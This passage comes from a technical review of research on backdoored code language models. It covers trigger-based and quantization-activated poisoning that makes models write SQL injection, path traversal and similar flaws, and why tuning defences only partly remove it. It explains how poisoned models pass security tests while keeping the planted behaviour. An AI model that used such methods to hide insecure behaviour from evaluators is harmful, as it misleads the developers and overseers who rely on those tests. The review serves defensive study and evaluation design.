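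A paired test would suit these results better than Fisher's test, though, because every method was tested on the same 36 prompts. Some prompts elicit insecure code more readily than others, and comparing results prompt by prompt cancels out that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions.

McNemar's exact test is the standard choice for yes-or-no results. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare two models. The test ignores prompts where the outcome stayed the same. It counts the prompts that changed from vulnerable to secure (b) and from secure to vulnerable (c), then calculates how often b + c fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly.

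The published totals give b − c but not b or c separately. For SVEN the difference is nine, so the p-value is 0.004 if nine prompts became secure and none became vulnerable, but 0.12 if 18 became secure and nine became vulnerable, which the table also allows. For prefix and prompt tuning, the possible p-values run from 0.002 to 0.03, so their improvement would pass the 0.05 standard before any correction for the number of methods. Anyone could run the proper test if the paper listed the result for each prompt before tuning and under each method, 288 yes-or-no answers in all.

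Even that test would treat the 36 prompts as independent, although nine prompts about the same weakness are probably similar. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the error bars on one reading-comprehension test three times as wide.

The results for single weaknesses are weaker still. The usual formula for error bars gives a width of zero when a model fails on none of nine prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against it for small tests and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For zero out of nine, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 30%, so the apparent elimination of cross-site scripting is compatible with the model still producing it quite often. For comparison, Aghakhani and colleagues used 40 prompts per weakness and generated 50 suggestions for each at three temperatures, a total of 6,000 outputs.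 (The temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token.)

### No result for a clean model

The paper does not report how often an unpoisoned CodeGen 6B writes vulnerable code on the same 36 prompts, so it is unclear whether the seven failures left after prefix or prompt tuning come from the poisoning or from the model's ordinary tendency to write insecure code. If a clean model would also fail on seven prompts, tuning brought the poisoned model back to normal, but if it would fail on only one, a third of the poisoning's effect remains.

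Aghakhani and colleagues did test their clean model in the original TrojanPuzzle study. It never produced the cross-site scripting or deserialization payloads, and with one suggestion per prompt it produced the path traversal and SQL injection payloads on 2.5% of prompts. These figures don't transfer well to the experiment by Lee and colleagues, because the original study used CodeGen versions with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters and counted only the exact planted code. Lee and colleagues used CodeGen 6B, though they describe it as the model from that study.

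The paper's main experiment, on unpoisoned models, gives a rough estimate of how many triggered prompts a clean model would fail. In that experiment, CodeGen 6B wrote 486 programs, one for each of 81 prompts at six temperatures. Of these, 248 compiled, and 87 of those were insecure, which is 18% of all the programs or 35% of those that compiled. At these rates, a clean model would fail on about 6 or 13 of the 36 triggered prompts, so the seven remaining failures could all be unrelated to the trigger. However, Lee and colleagues had reworded the prompts in the main experiment if ordinary models wrote vulnerable code less than 30% or more than 90% of the time, and it's unclear whether they did the same with the triggered prompts.

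The paper also reports no results for prompts without the trigger, so readers can't separate the trigger's effect from the model's general tendency to write insecure code. It doesn't report how much of the poisoned model's code compiled after tuning, either. If tuning made the model write some broken programs, they might have counted as free of vulnerabilities.

The unpoisoned CodeGen 6B results make broken code an unlikely explanation for the best scores:

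| Method | Programs that compile | Programs that compile and are secure | HumanEval pass@1 | Triggered failures in the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 33.1% | 26.0% | 19 of 36 |
| Prompt | 60.3% | 47.1% | 28.8% | 7 of 36 |
| SVEN | 59.7% | 46.5% | 26.5% | 10 of 36 |
| Prefix | 58.4% | 44.4% | 27.3% | 7 of 36 |
| LoRA | 52.1% | 38.1% | 26.3% | 11 of 36 |
| P-tuning | 53.3% | 36.4% | 26.3% | 9 of 36 |
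| QLoRA | 45.3% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 16 of 36 |
| (IA)³ | 47.3% | 28.0% | 25.2% | 11 of 36 |

Prompt tuning raised both the overall secure rate and HumanEval pass@1 on all eight unpoisoned models in the study. The 16-billion-parameter CodeGen2 reached the highest secure rate, 80.9%, up from 67.3%. QLoRA lowered pass@1 on all eight models.

These gains depend heavily on temperature. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, prompt tuning lowered CodeGen 6B's overall secure rate from 27.2% to 19.8%. At a temperature of one, it raised the rate from 42.0% to 67.9%. Lee and colleagues don't give the temperature for the poisoning experiment, so prompt tuning might do much worse against the trigger at a low temperature. The paper's numbers are also not fully consistent. The six temperature results for prompt-tuned CodeGen2 16B average 71.4%, almost ten points below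 the overall figure.

Finally, the study had no comparison copy of the model tuned on ordinary code, ideally the same files before they were repaired. This may matter because (IA)³ made the unpoisoned model slightly less secure, yet triggered failures in the poisoned model fell from 19 to 11. If that drop isn't chance, further training of almost any kind may have weakened the trigger.

### Common triggers and an unusual SQL payload

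The differences between weaknesses fit the idea that tuning works better when its data contain the trigger, which here is an ordinary coding context. Aghakhani and colleagues counted the relevant files in 2.2 GB of GitHub code, which roughly indicates how common each context is. The last column below combines the results of all seven tuning methods, with nine prompts for each method.

| Weakness | Files with the relevant context | Vulnerable after tuning |
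|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1,345 | 3 of 63 (5%) |
| Unsafe deserialization | 862 | 15 of 63 (24%) |
| SQL injection | 249 | 26 of 63 (41%) |
| Path traversal | 88 | 27 of 63 (43%) |

Fewer failures remained for weaknesses with more common contexts. But this pattern rests on only four weaknesses, and other explanations fit too. Cross-site scripting was the hardest payload to plant in the original study, perhaps because its insecure call is rare. That call appeared seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for the path traversal call. A weakly planted payload should be easier to train away. Also, the two weaknesses with the most remaining failures are the ones that even the clean 350-million-parameter model sometimes produced.

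Trigger coverage could also explain why these results look so much better than those of Zhao and colleagues, in whose text classifiers the triggers survived similar tuning almost intact. Two of their triggers were a rare word and a fixed sentence, which clean reviews would hardly ever contain. After LoRA tuning of the BERT model, these still worked on 99.7% and 100% of reviews. The third trigger, a type of sentence structure, still worked on 79.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the clean training data may have contained the same structure.

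LoRA's middling result has another possible cause. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analysed a single layer of a poisoned classifier and proved that, under certain assumptions, a LoRA correction multiplied by a scale s overrides the trigger whenever

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the poisoned weights and the correction, respectively, can stretch an input. ρ_bd is how strongly the trigger pushes toward the attacker's answer. ρ_eff, which must be positive, is how strongly the correction favours the right answer on clean inputs, minus the most the trigger can disturb it.

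In the classifiers they measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre. If σ_Δ were a tenth of σ_pre and the two ρ values were equal, s would have to exceed 10, but the setting Lee and colleagues used for models of this size gives s = 2. This is only suggestive, because a language model has many layers and the ratio of σ_Δ to σ_pre for CodeGen is unknown.

How often the payload's CWE appears in the tuning data does not explain the results well. SQL injection made up 15% of the vulnerabilities that the analysers found in the tuning files, second only to cross-site scripting. Prompt and prefix tuning cut SQL and command injection by about 92% in the unpoisoned models but hardly reduced path traversal. In the poisoned model, they cut path traversal by at least half but did not reduce SQL injection.

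The form of the payload may explain the reversal. TrojanPuzzle's SQL payload is a parameterised query, normally the recommended protection against SQL injection, with added quotation marks that defeat the protection. Training on correct queries therefore reinforces nearly every token of the payload. The path traversal payload is a different function call from the safe one, so training can reinforce a clear alternative.

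A static analyser might also classify the SQL payload as secure. Lee and colleagues do not say whether they counted only the planted code, so in that case some of the remaining SQL injections could be ordinary ones.

They conclude that prefix and prompt tuning show promise against some planted vulnerabilities but are insufficient against SQL injection and path traversal. In their introduction, they go further, calling such tuning "an effective defense against adversarial training data contamination" and saying that both methods eliminated the deserialization flaw, although prefix tuning left one case. The evidence better supports the more cautious conclusion. Prefix and prompt tuning probably did reduce vulnerable code on these prompts, but it is unknown how much of that reduction came from weakening the trigger. Running the clean CodeGen 6B on the same 36 prompts would take little compute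 and help narrow this down.

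## SVEN and clean fine-tuning against a trigger made of code formatting

*Poison with Style* measures how often the unpoisoned model writes vulnerable code on the same prompts and how often the poisoned model does so without the trigger. Lee and colleagues left out both comparisons. The paper also tests newer models and uses 800 prompts per weakness instead of nine. The results are worse for defenders. Fine-tuning on secure code barely weakened most of the planted behaviours. SVEN cut the attack success rate to about 20%, but nearly half of the generated code no longer compiled.

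### The trigger and the tests

The trigger is the layout of the developer's own code, such as its line breaks and indentation. Most of the experiments use the layout produced by Yapf, an automatic formatter for Python. The attacker publishes the poisoned model and does not need to alter anyone's prompts, because the developers' editors apply the formatting.

The main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The researchers poisoned a separate copy for each of five weaknesses: improper input validation (CWE-20), path traversal (CWE-22), operating-system command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). They ran most of the defence tests on a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, poisoned in the same way.

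Each test prompt is a Python file with one function missing. The model fills the gap once, at a temperature of zero, and CodeQL checks the completed file for the targeted weakness. The attack success rate here is a share of all prompts, including those whose completions don't compile.

On the main test set of synthetic files, the poisoned 32-billion-parameter models wrote the planted vulnerability on 87% of prompts with the trigger and 17% without it, averaged over the five weaknesses. The original model's rates were 12% and 18%, so nearly all of the increase on triggered prompts comes from the poisoning. SQL injection was the hardest weakness to plant, appearing on 67% of triggered prompts.

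### How much of SVEN's effect was broken code

When the researchers attached SVEN to poisoned models, the attack success rate fell to about 20%, and the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. They concluded that the attack success rate had dropped mainly because so much of the code was broken. That can be checked with a simple identity, assuming that a program that doesn't compile never counts as vulnerable:

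attack success rate = share of programs that compile × share of compiling programs that are vulnerable

If SVEN had broken programs at random and made none of them safer, the attack success rate would have fallen in proportion to the compilation rate, to 53/99 of its earlier value. But the breakage may not have been random, because a prefix that steers the model away from the payload halfway through a line could easily break the programs that would have been vulnerable. At the extreme, all 46 percentage points of newly broken code would come from those programs.

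The answer depends on which prompts the researchers used, which they do not report. They describe the SVEN results in a few sentences, without a table, and do not name the model or the weaknesses. The calculation below uses the average triggered rates of the poisoned 32-billion-parameter models on each of the paper's three kinds of test files.

| Test files | Attack success before SVEN | If programs broke at random | If only vulnerable programs broke |
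|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files | 87% | 47% | 41% |
| Real files related to the weakness | 73% | 39% | 27% |
| Random real files | 38% | 21% | 0% |

On the synthetic files, broken code can't explain a fall to 20%. On the random real files, it explains the whole fall almost exactly.

The researchers more likely tested SVEN on the synthetic files, because they used those for the safety prompts and for every fine-tuning defence. The smaller model averaged 86% on these files, so the first row would hardly change if they had tested SVEN on that model instead. If they did use the synthetic files, broken code accounts for about 41 of the 67 points by which the attack success rate fell, and for 46 at most. Broken code would then be the main cause, as the researchers say, but safer code would account for at least 21 points.

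The vulnerable share of the code that compiled would have dropped from 88% to 38%, and the 38% would be lower still if CodeQL also flagged some of the programs that did not compile. The share of all outputs that compiled and were free of the targeted weakness would have risen from 12% to 33%. SVEN would then have done a fair amount against the trigger, but few developers would accept so many programs that do not compile.

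Even on this more favourable reading, the results don't show that SVEN weakened the trigger's own effect, because the paper gives no rate for SVEN on prompts without the trigger. It also gives no breakdown by weakness, which matters for CWE-20 because He and Vechev's training data for SVEN cover the other four weaknesses but not that one. It's unclear whether the researchers reused those data.

### Why SVEN broke so much code

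The damage is surprising given SVEN's earlier results. On the five unpoisoned models that He and Vechev tested, the secure prefix never lowered HumanEval pass@1 by more than 2.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that it slightly increased the share of CodeGen 6B's programs that compiled.

*Poison with Style* also reports that pass@1 fell from 78.5% to 66.6%, apparently when SVEN was attached to a clean model, though the wording is unclear. The 78.5% doesn't match the original 32-billion-parameter model's scores of 85.4% on HumanEval and 90.5% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, so the researchers may have used a different model.

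At least 66.6% of the clean model's programs must have compiled, since a program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests. Only 53% of the poisoned models' code compiled. SVEN therefore damaged the poisoned models' output more than the clean model's, either because the models were poisoned or because they were filling gaps in files rather than solving benchmark problems.

A conflict between the prefix and the trigger could be causing the broken programs. If so, they should come mostly from triggered prompts, but the paper doesn't report compilation rates with and without the trigger.

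Another possible explanation is that SVEN's prefix disrupted the output format. The researchers trained their models to put the finished function between special tags. SVEN's usual training examples are plain functions from GitHub, so its KL term does nothing to preserve the tags. Damaged tags could leave stray text in the file, and a correct function would then fail to compile.

SVEN's settings may also have been wrong for these models. Too much weight on the contrastive loss makes the generated code less likely to work, and *Poison with Style* does not report the loss weights. The 12-point drop in pass@1 on a clean model suggests that the prefix needed more tuning before it could be a fair test of SVEN as a defence, so the result is better evidence about this implementation than about the method in general.

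### Fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts

For the clean fine-tuning test, the researchers used LoRA to train the poisoned seven-billion-parameter models on 8,000 secure scripts from the *Sleeper Agents* data, none of which had the trigger. In a second version, they formatted a similar set in five popular Python styles, including the trigger style, with about 1,500 scripts in each.

They also tried *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a defence that trains a model to stay secure while artificial changes to its internal activations stand in for the unknown trigger.

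Each cell below gives the percentage of prompts that led to vulnerable code with the trigger, then without it.

| Weakness | No defence | Secure scripts | Secure scripts in five styles | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 97.6 / 2.8 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 88.6 / 20.5 | 93.4 / 5.5 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 85.8 / 13.2 | 81.9 / 13.7 | 83.4 / 18.5 | 81.8 / 13.5 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 90.7 / 22.3 | 82.3 / 41.6 | 82.3 / 41.6 | 87.8 / 24.2 |
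| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 85.8 / 23.8 | 84.6 / 27.0 | 84.4 / 27.0 | 80.7 / 26.3 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 72.4 / 17.2 | 60.2 / 16.5 | not reported | 57.8 / 14.9 |

With 800 prompts per weakness, a change of less than about four percentage points could be chance. By that standard, plain fine-tuning had no measurable effect on the planted input validation flaw or cross-site scripting, and its effect on path traversal was borderline.

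SQL injection is the clearest success. Its triggered rate fell by 12 points while its untriggered rate stayed about the same, so the trigger seems to have weakened, though it still raised the rate by almost 44 points.

The paper's text does not match these figures for SQL injection. According to the text, more than 75% of completions remained vulnerable after fine-tuning, and BEEAR left the attack success rate above 80% for every weakness. The table gives 60.2% for SQL injection after fine-tuning and 57.8% after BEEAR. The text also states that fine-tuning reduced cross-site scripting slightly more than the other weaknesses, although the drop was only 1.2 points. The text may describe an earlier set of results. Even the lower figures are more than three times the untriggered rates, so the mismatch doesn't change the overall conclusion.

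The command injection figures are harder to trust because the paper's results for plain fine-tuning and for the five styles contain exactly the same pair of numbers, 82.3% and 41.6%. A copying error is more likely than two separately trained models agreeing to a tenth of a point on both measures. If the plain fine-tuning figures are correct, the rate without the trigger nearly doubled, from 22.3% to 41.6%, which would mean that training on secure code made the model much less secure on ordinary prompts.

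If it is an error, the numbers probably belong to the five-style run, and the effect of plain fine-tuning on command injection is unknown. The five-style run also raised the untriggered rate for input validation by 18 points, whereas plain fine-tuning raised no other untriggered rate by more than about three.

### Training on the trigger without removing it

The five-style run matters most for the theory because about a fifth of its training examples paired the trigger with secure code. According to the gradient argument, such examples should work much better than ordinary ones. But the triggered rates fell by only nine points for input validation, eight for command injection (if that figure is right), and two or less for the other two weaknesses.

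One possible reason is that the scripts contained the trigger but not the kind of task in which the payload appears. On random real files with the trigger, the poisoned 32-billion-parameter model wrote SQL injection only 1% of the time, presumably because few of the missing functions involved a database. On secure scripts that have the trigger but involve unrelated tasks, there would be almost no insecure behavior for training to correct. The paper doesn't report how many of the 8,000 scripts involve the five weaknesses.

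That explanation works badly for cross-site scripting. There the trigger produced the vulnerability on 83% of random files, so training on varied scripts should have met the payload often. Still, the triggered rate barely moved, from 85.8% to 84.4%. (The 83% comes from the larger model, and the smaller one may behave differently.)

The repair may have used too few examples. The researchers planted each weakness with between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, after first training the model to recognise formatting styles on about 100,000 ordinary scripts. Rubel and colleagues, whose fine-pruning worked much better, repaired their model with about as much code as they had used to poison it. LoRA may also have limited the repair, although the researchers had used it to plant the behaviour too.

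The rise in vulnerable code without the trigger needs a different explanation. The poisoned models begin each answer with a short remark, hidden from the developer, on whether the file follows the trigger style. In the five-style run, every training answer named a style. The models may have learned to name a style for unformatted files too, and may sometimes have named the trigger style and then written the payload. This is speculative, but it fits the input validation results, where the rates with and without the trigger moved closer together.

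### BEEAR, safety prompts and other checks

In their own test of BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues used a *Sleeper Agents* model whose trigger was a fixed phrase giving the year. BEEAR reduced the number of tasks with unsafe code on triggered prompts from eight of 17 to none. Against the formatting trigger, it lowered the attack success rate by only three to five points for four of the weaknesses and by about 15 points for SQL injection.

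The researchers attribute the weak result to a mismatch with BEEAR's central assumption, that a trigger shifts a model's internal activations in a consistent direction. When they plotted the 32-billion-parameter model's activations in two dimensions, prompts with and without the trigger did not separate in the early layers and separated only slightly after the sixteenth. Their explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because a two-dimensional plot can miss a direction that exists in thousands of dimensions, and they ran BEEAR on the smaller model.

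The researchers placed instructions to write secure code before the prompts for the 32-billion-parameter models, but no rate changed by more than half a point, with or without the trigger. Since the instructions failed on ordinary prompts too, this is only weak evidence about the trigger in particular. The instructions were also quite general. The researchers told the model to validate inputs, sanitize user data and use trusted libraries, but none of the ten examples in the appendix names a specific weakness.

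Changing the formatting was only slightly more useful. When the researchers altered up to five of Yapf's settings, the attack success rate for input validation dropped from about 97% to about 91%. An attacker who had prepared for such changes kept it above 98%. The researchers did not report what happens if a defender runs a different formatter on the file before giving it to the model.

Finally, they passed the smaller model's vulnerable code through CodeShield, Meta's tool for scanning generated code. It caught about 74% of the command injections but none of the input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting flaws. The rates were nearly the same without the trigger, so CodeShield seems to miss the other three kinds of flaw in general.

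### The missing test of SafeCoder

The lay summary of *Poison with Style* says the attack defeated "state-of-the-art protective fine-tuning". That is fair for BEEAR, but the researchers did not test SafeCoder or its successors. Their two fine-tuning runs on secure scripts rewarded secure code without penalizing vulnerable code. SVEN does penalize vulnerable code, but it leaves the poisoned weights unchanged. The researchers did not try retraining a poisoned model's weights with a loss that directly penalizes vulnerable code.

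Such a test would be fairly easy to run on the seven-billion-parameter models. A formatting trigger is also unusually easy for the defender to cover, because a few widely available tools can put every example in a security dataset into all the common styles. The training data would then contain the trigger, the relevant coding task and the secure answer together, even though the defender did not know which style was the trigger. Training a second copy of the model on the same examples in their original formatting would show how much of any improvement came from covering the trigger.

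The researchers also planted a fixed-phrase trigger for comparison but reported no defence results for it. It is therefore unclear whether a formatting trigger is unusually hard to remove by training, or whether fine-tuning on 8,000 scripts and a badly fitting prefix would also have failed against an ordinary phrase.

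## When a tuned model tests as secure and the planted behaviour remains

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) used SafeCoder to make a poisoned model look safe. The model writes insecure code once it is quantized, so the user's prompt needs no trigger. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits each instead of 32, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding changes the weights slightly but normally has little effect on what the model writes.

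### Secure until compressed

Egashira and colleagues first trained ordinary models to write insecure code. They then gave these models SafeCoder training under a constraint that kept each model's quantized version unchanged. The full-precision model that the attacker publishes has therefore had real security tuning, but anyone who quantizes it gets a model that writes insecure code.

The security rate here is the share of completions in which a static analyser found no vulnerability. The test prompts covered the four Python weaknesses used in training. "8-bit" refers to LLM.int8(), a common quantization method.

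| Model | Security, original | Security, attacked, full precision | Security, attacked, 8-bit | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, attacked, full precision | HumanEval, attacked, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 14.9% | 18.0% | 16.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 20.2% | 23.6% | 19.8% |
| StarCoder-7B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 23.0% |
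| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 43.6% |

At full precision, the attacked version of StarCoder-3B scored higher than the original on both security and HumanEval, so a developer comparing the two would pick the attacked one. Once quantized, it wrote secure code less than 3% of the time, but its HumanEval score was still almost the same as the original's. Two 4-bit formats gave similar results, with security rates of 7.2% and 5.6%.

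A year later, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, the file format used by the popular programs Ollama and llama.cpp. An untouched Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters had a security rate of 71.5%. Attacked versions scored 99.7% to 100% at full precision, but 13.5% to 20.0% once quantized to the GGUF type each was built for. One attacked model, built for nine GGUF types at once, scored 100% at full precision and 11.3% to 44.4% after quantization.

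Someone other than the model's publisher often compresses it to GGUF and uploads the result, so the person who runs the model may never have had the full-precision version that passed the security test. *Widening the Gap* describes an attack that also works with AWQ, GPTQ and another family of GGUF types, so avoiding one vulnerable format gives little protection.

In all of these experiments, the attacker ran the training that made the full-precision model look secure. The results show that a high security score doesn't guarantee that the planted behaviour is gone, even when the model was trained with SafeCoder's own losses. They don't show that the behaviour would survive a defender's tuning, which has no such constraint.

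### Would a defender's own tuning break it?

In the closest test, from the 2024 paper, Egashira and colleagues took the one-billion-parameter StarCoder they had trained to write insecure code and gave it SafeCoder training without the constraint. The security gap between full precision and the quantized versions disappeared (the smallest gap across the formats was −3.6 percentage points, against 53.2 with the constraint). This is encouraging for SafeCoder, but the starting model wrote insecure code at full precision, so the loss had a lot of insecure behaviour to correct. A defender who downloads the attacked model starts with one that already writes secure code at full precision, which leaves the loss less to correct.

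In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) took attacked models, fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data, as a user might, and then quantized them. The hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, not insecure code. The table gives the share of harmful requests that one model, InternLM2-Chat-1.8B, fulfilled after quantization. The second row is for a version of the attack designed to survive fine-tuning.

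| Passes over the instruction data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack based on the 2024 method | 94% | 44% | 14% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Attack designed to last | 92% | 78% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 11% |

Two passes removed most of the effect of the first attack, and five removed most of the effect of the second. In image classifiers, *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) had already found that fine-tuning eliminated behaviour activated by quantization. So a defender who retrains all the weights with SafeCoder would probably disrupt this kind of attack, perhaps mainly just by changing the weights. No one appears to have tested this with insecure code.

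Other tuning methods freeze the original weights. If a defender trains a SVEN prefix or a LoRA add-on at full precision, keeps it separate, and then quantizes the base model, the result is the attacker's insecure model with an add-on attached. The add-on was trained on a model that already wrote secure code, so by the gradient argument it may have learned little about avoiding the payload. Training the add-on on the quantized model, as QLoRA does, should work better if the deployed model uses the same format, because the insecure code would then appear during training.

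Quantization might also undo a repair that the attacker didn't plan for, since rounding can erase a small change to a weight. Liu and Yan (*AGENTQ*, 2026) warn that repairing a model at full precision and then quantizing it again can reactivate a backdoor that the repair had suppressed. They add that this effect is essentially unstudied. It would be easy to check in an ordinary poisoned code model by measuring the attack success rate before and after quantization.

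### Defences against the compression attack

The simplest defence adds random noise to the weights before quantization. In the 2024 experiments on Phi-2, the right amount of noise raised the 8-bit model's security rate from 18.5% to 97.5% and left its HumanEval score at 47.8%. A tenth of that noise raised the security rate to only 32.6%, and ten times as much reduced the HumanEval score to 13.8%. The right amount varies by model. Egashira and colleagues needed only a tenth as much noise for Llama 3.1 as for a smaller Qwen model.

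Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) propose a more targeted correction, QVec, in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*. It measures how quantization shifts the weights, moves the original weights a little in the opposite direction, and then quantizes them. On attacked versions of StarCoder-1B whose quantized security rates were 2.7% to 4.7%, QVec raised the rates to 77% to 90%, while noise raised them to 48% to 67%. The comparison slightly understates the effect of noise, because the model that reached only 48% with noise was just 49% secure at full precision.

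Seo, Park and Park (2026) point out in *ReQOR* that QVec's setting is chosen partly by measuring attack success, which a defender who doesn't know about the attack cannot do. Their method needs only harmless prompts and the full-precision model. It reduced attacks that inject content, cause needless refusals or make the model comply with harmful requests, but they did not test it on insecure code.

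These defences don't help much with an ordinary trigger. ReQOR uses the full-precision model's computation as its reference, and Yang and colleagues say that QVec does not cover backdoors already active at full precision. If a rare comment makes the full-precision model write `send_file`, a faithful copy of that model will do the same.

### Normal on standard questions, abnormal in a coding context

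A model can also pass its tests because the test prompts don't resemble the training data that caused the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Conditional misalignment* without planting a trigger. They started with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. Such models can also misbehave outside programming, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

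Dubiński and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers per question from each of three training runs. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. But when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same prompt.

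The remaining effect is real but very small. If the rate covers all 2,400 answers, about ten of them showed the misbehaviour. It was concentrated in two of the eight questions. Even with the coding prompt, most of the insecure code's effect on the model was no longer visible.

The effect was much larger when the insecure code and the harmless chat were mixed in a single training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, so a test that used only the standard questions would have missed nearly all of the misaligned answers.

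These experiments measured general misbehaviour, not how often the models still wrote vulnerable code. The repair data were ordinary conversations with no security objective, so for code models the results bear mainly on fine-tuning with clean data and only indirectly on SafeCoder. They still weaken the case for treating a secure result on one fixed set of prompts as evidence that the planted behaviour is gone, especially if those prompts look nothing like the code an attacker might have used.

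### What a test for removal must include

The tester should run the exact file that users will run, at the precision used in deployment, and test again if the format changes. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal reason: many full-precision models with different behaviour can round to the same quantized model.

They also found that results in one quantization format don't predict results in another. They trained a translation model to swap the words for friend and foe after 8-bit quantization. It swapped 84% of the relevant terms in that format, 46% in one 4-bit format and 5% in two others. An unpoisoned model compressed the same way should go through the same test, to separate the effect of the attack from any ordinary effect of compression.

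Tests can miss planted behaviour if they don't try varied contexts at the precision the model will run at. Liu and Yan built tool-using agents that misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger and the model is quantized. At full precision, the trigger worked on none of the test inputs. In the most effective quantized format for each model and task, it worked on 76% to 100% of them. A team that tried possible triggers only at full precision and ran only ordinary prompts on the quantized model would have found nothing.

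Tests of code models should repeat the same task across different frameworks, formatting styles, file headers and comments. A theme can act as a trigger, as well as an exact string. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip. A prompt that nearly matches the trigger can still fail to set off the planted behaviour, as with some of the *Sleeper Agents* models.

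The test also needs enough samples. If a payload appears in 0.41% of outputs, a tester needs about 730 independent outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 36, the number of triggered prompts Lee and colleagues used, the chance is about 14%.

To see whether the planted behaviour can be brought back, the tester should detach any add-on, quantize the model, and train it briefly on unrelated code, measuring the payload with and without the known trigger after each step. Neither Lee and colleagues nor *Poison with Style* appears to have tried to revive a payload after tuning.

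Another check is to retrain both the repaired model and one that was never poisoned on a few examples of the original trigger and payload. If the repaired model needs far fewer examples to learn the behaviour, part of the old link between trigger and payload probably remains. The comparison is necessary because this retraining can plant the behaviour even in a model that never had it. All of this requires knowing the trigger, so it works for researchers who planted the trigger themselves but not for someone who has downloaded a suspicious model.

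## What security tuning costs in working code

A model can also pass a security test by writing code that does nothing. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, asked a CodeGen model with SVEN's secure prefix for a function that pings an address supplied by the user. One answer contained only comments, so it counted as secure. If tuning did the same to a poisoned model, the model would stop writing the payload but would also fail to write the function the developer asked for.

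### Scoring the same programs for both

The secure-and-functional rate, which Fu and colleagues call secure-pass@1, excludes such answers because a program has to pass both the unit tests and the security check. Here is an invented example, with 100 outputs before tuning and 100 after:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 25 | 28 |
| Works but is insecure | 25 | 12 |
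| Broken, no vulnerability found | 30 | 50 |
| Broken and insecure | 20 | 10 |

The security rate rises from 55% to 78%, but the share of working programs falls from 50% to 40%. The secure-and-functional rate rises only from 25% to 28%.

The last figure can't be calculated from the other two. If 78% of programs are secure and 40% work, anywhere from 18% to 40% could be both secure and working. The usual practice is worse because it measures security on one set of tasks and function on another, such as HumanEval.

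For a poisoned model, the second row matters most, because a payload does damage in code that works well enough for a developer to keep. In the example, tuning cuts the number of working but insecure programs from 25 to 12, which is a benefit even though few of the gains are in usable code.

Unit tests alone would miss the payload. For example, one of Fu and colleagues' tasks asks for a Flask function that returns an image, and its unit test accepts either `send_file` or `send_from_directory`. Tests can also check security. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) counts a program as secure only if it withstands security tests when run, rather than relying on a static analyser.

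### The costs that the developers reported

He and Vechev measured SVEN's effect on function with HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within one try and within 100.

| Model | One try, original | One try, SVEN | 100 tries, original | 100 tries, SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 6.7 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 14.0 | 11.7 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 18.6 | 16.9 | 52.2 | 50.9 |
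| SantaCoder 1.3B | 13.8 | 13.2 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.7 | 16.8 | 46.6 | 46.0 |

These losses are small in absolute terms, and He and Vechev consider them minor, but 2.3 points is about a sixth of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's original first-try score. The results for 100 tries hardly changed, so the prefix seems to have made the model less reliable without greatly reducing what it can solve. InCoder's first-try score rose slightly.

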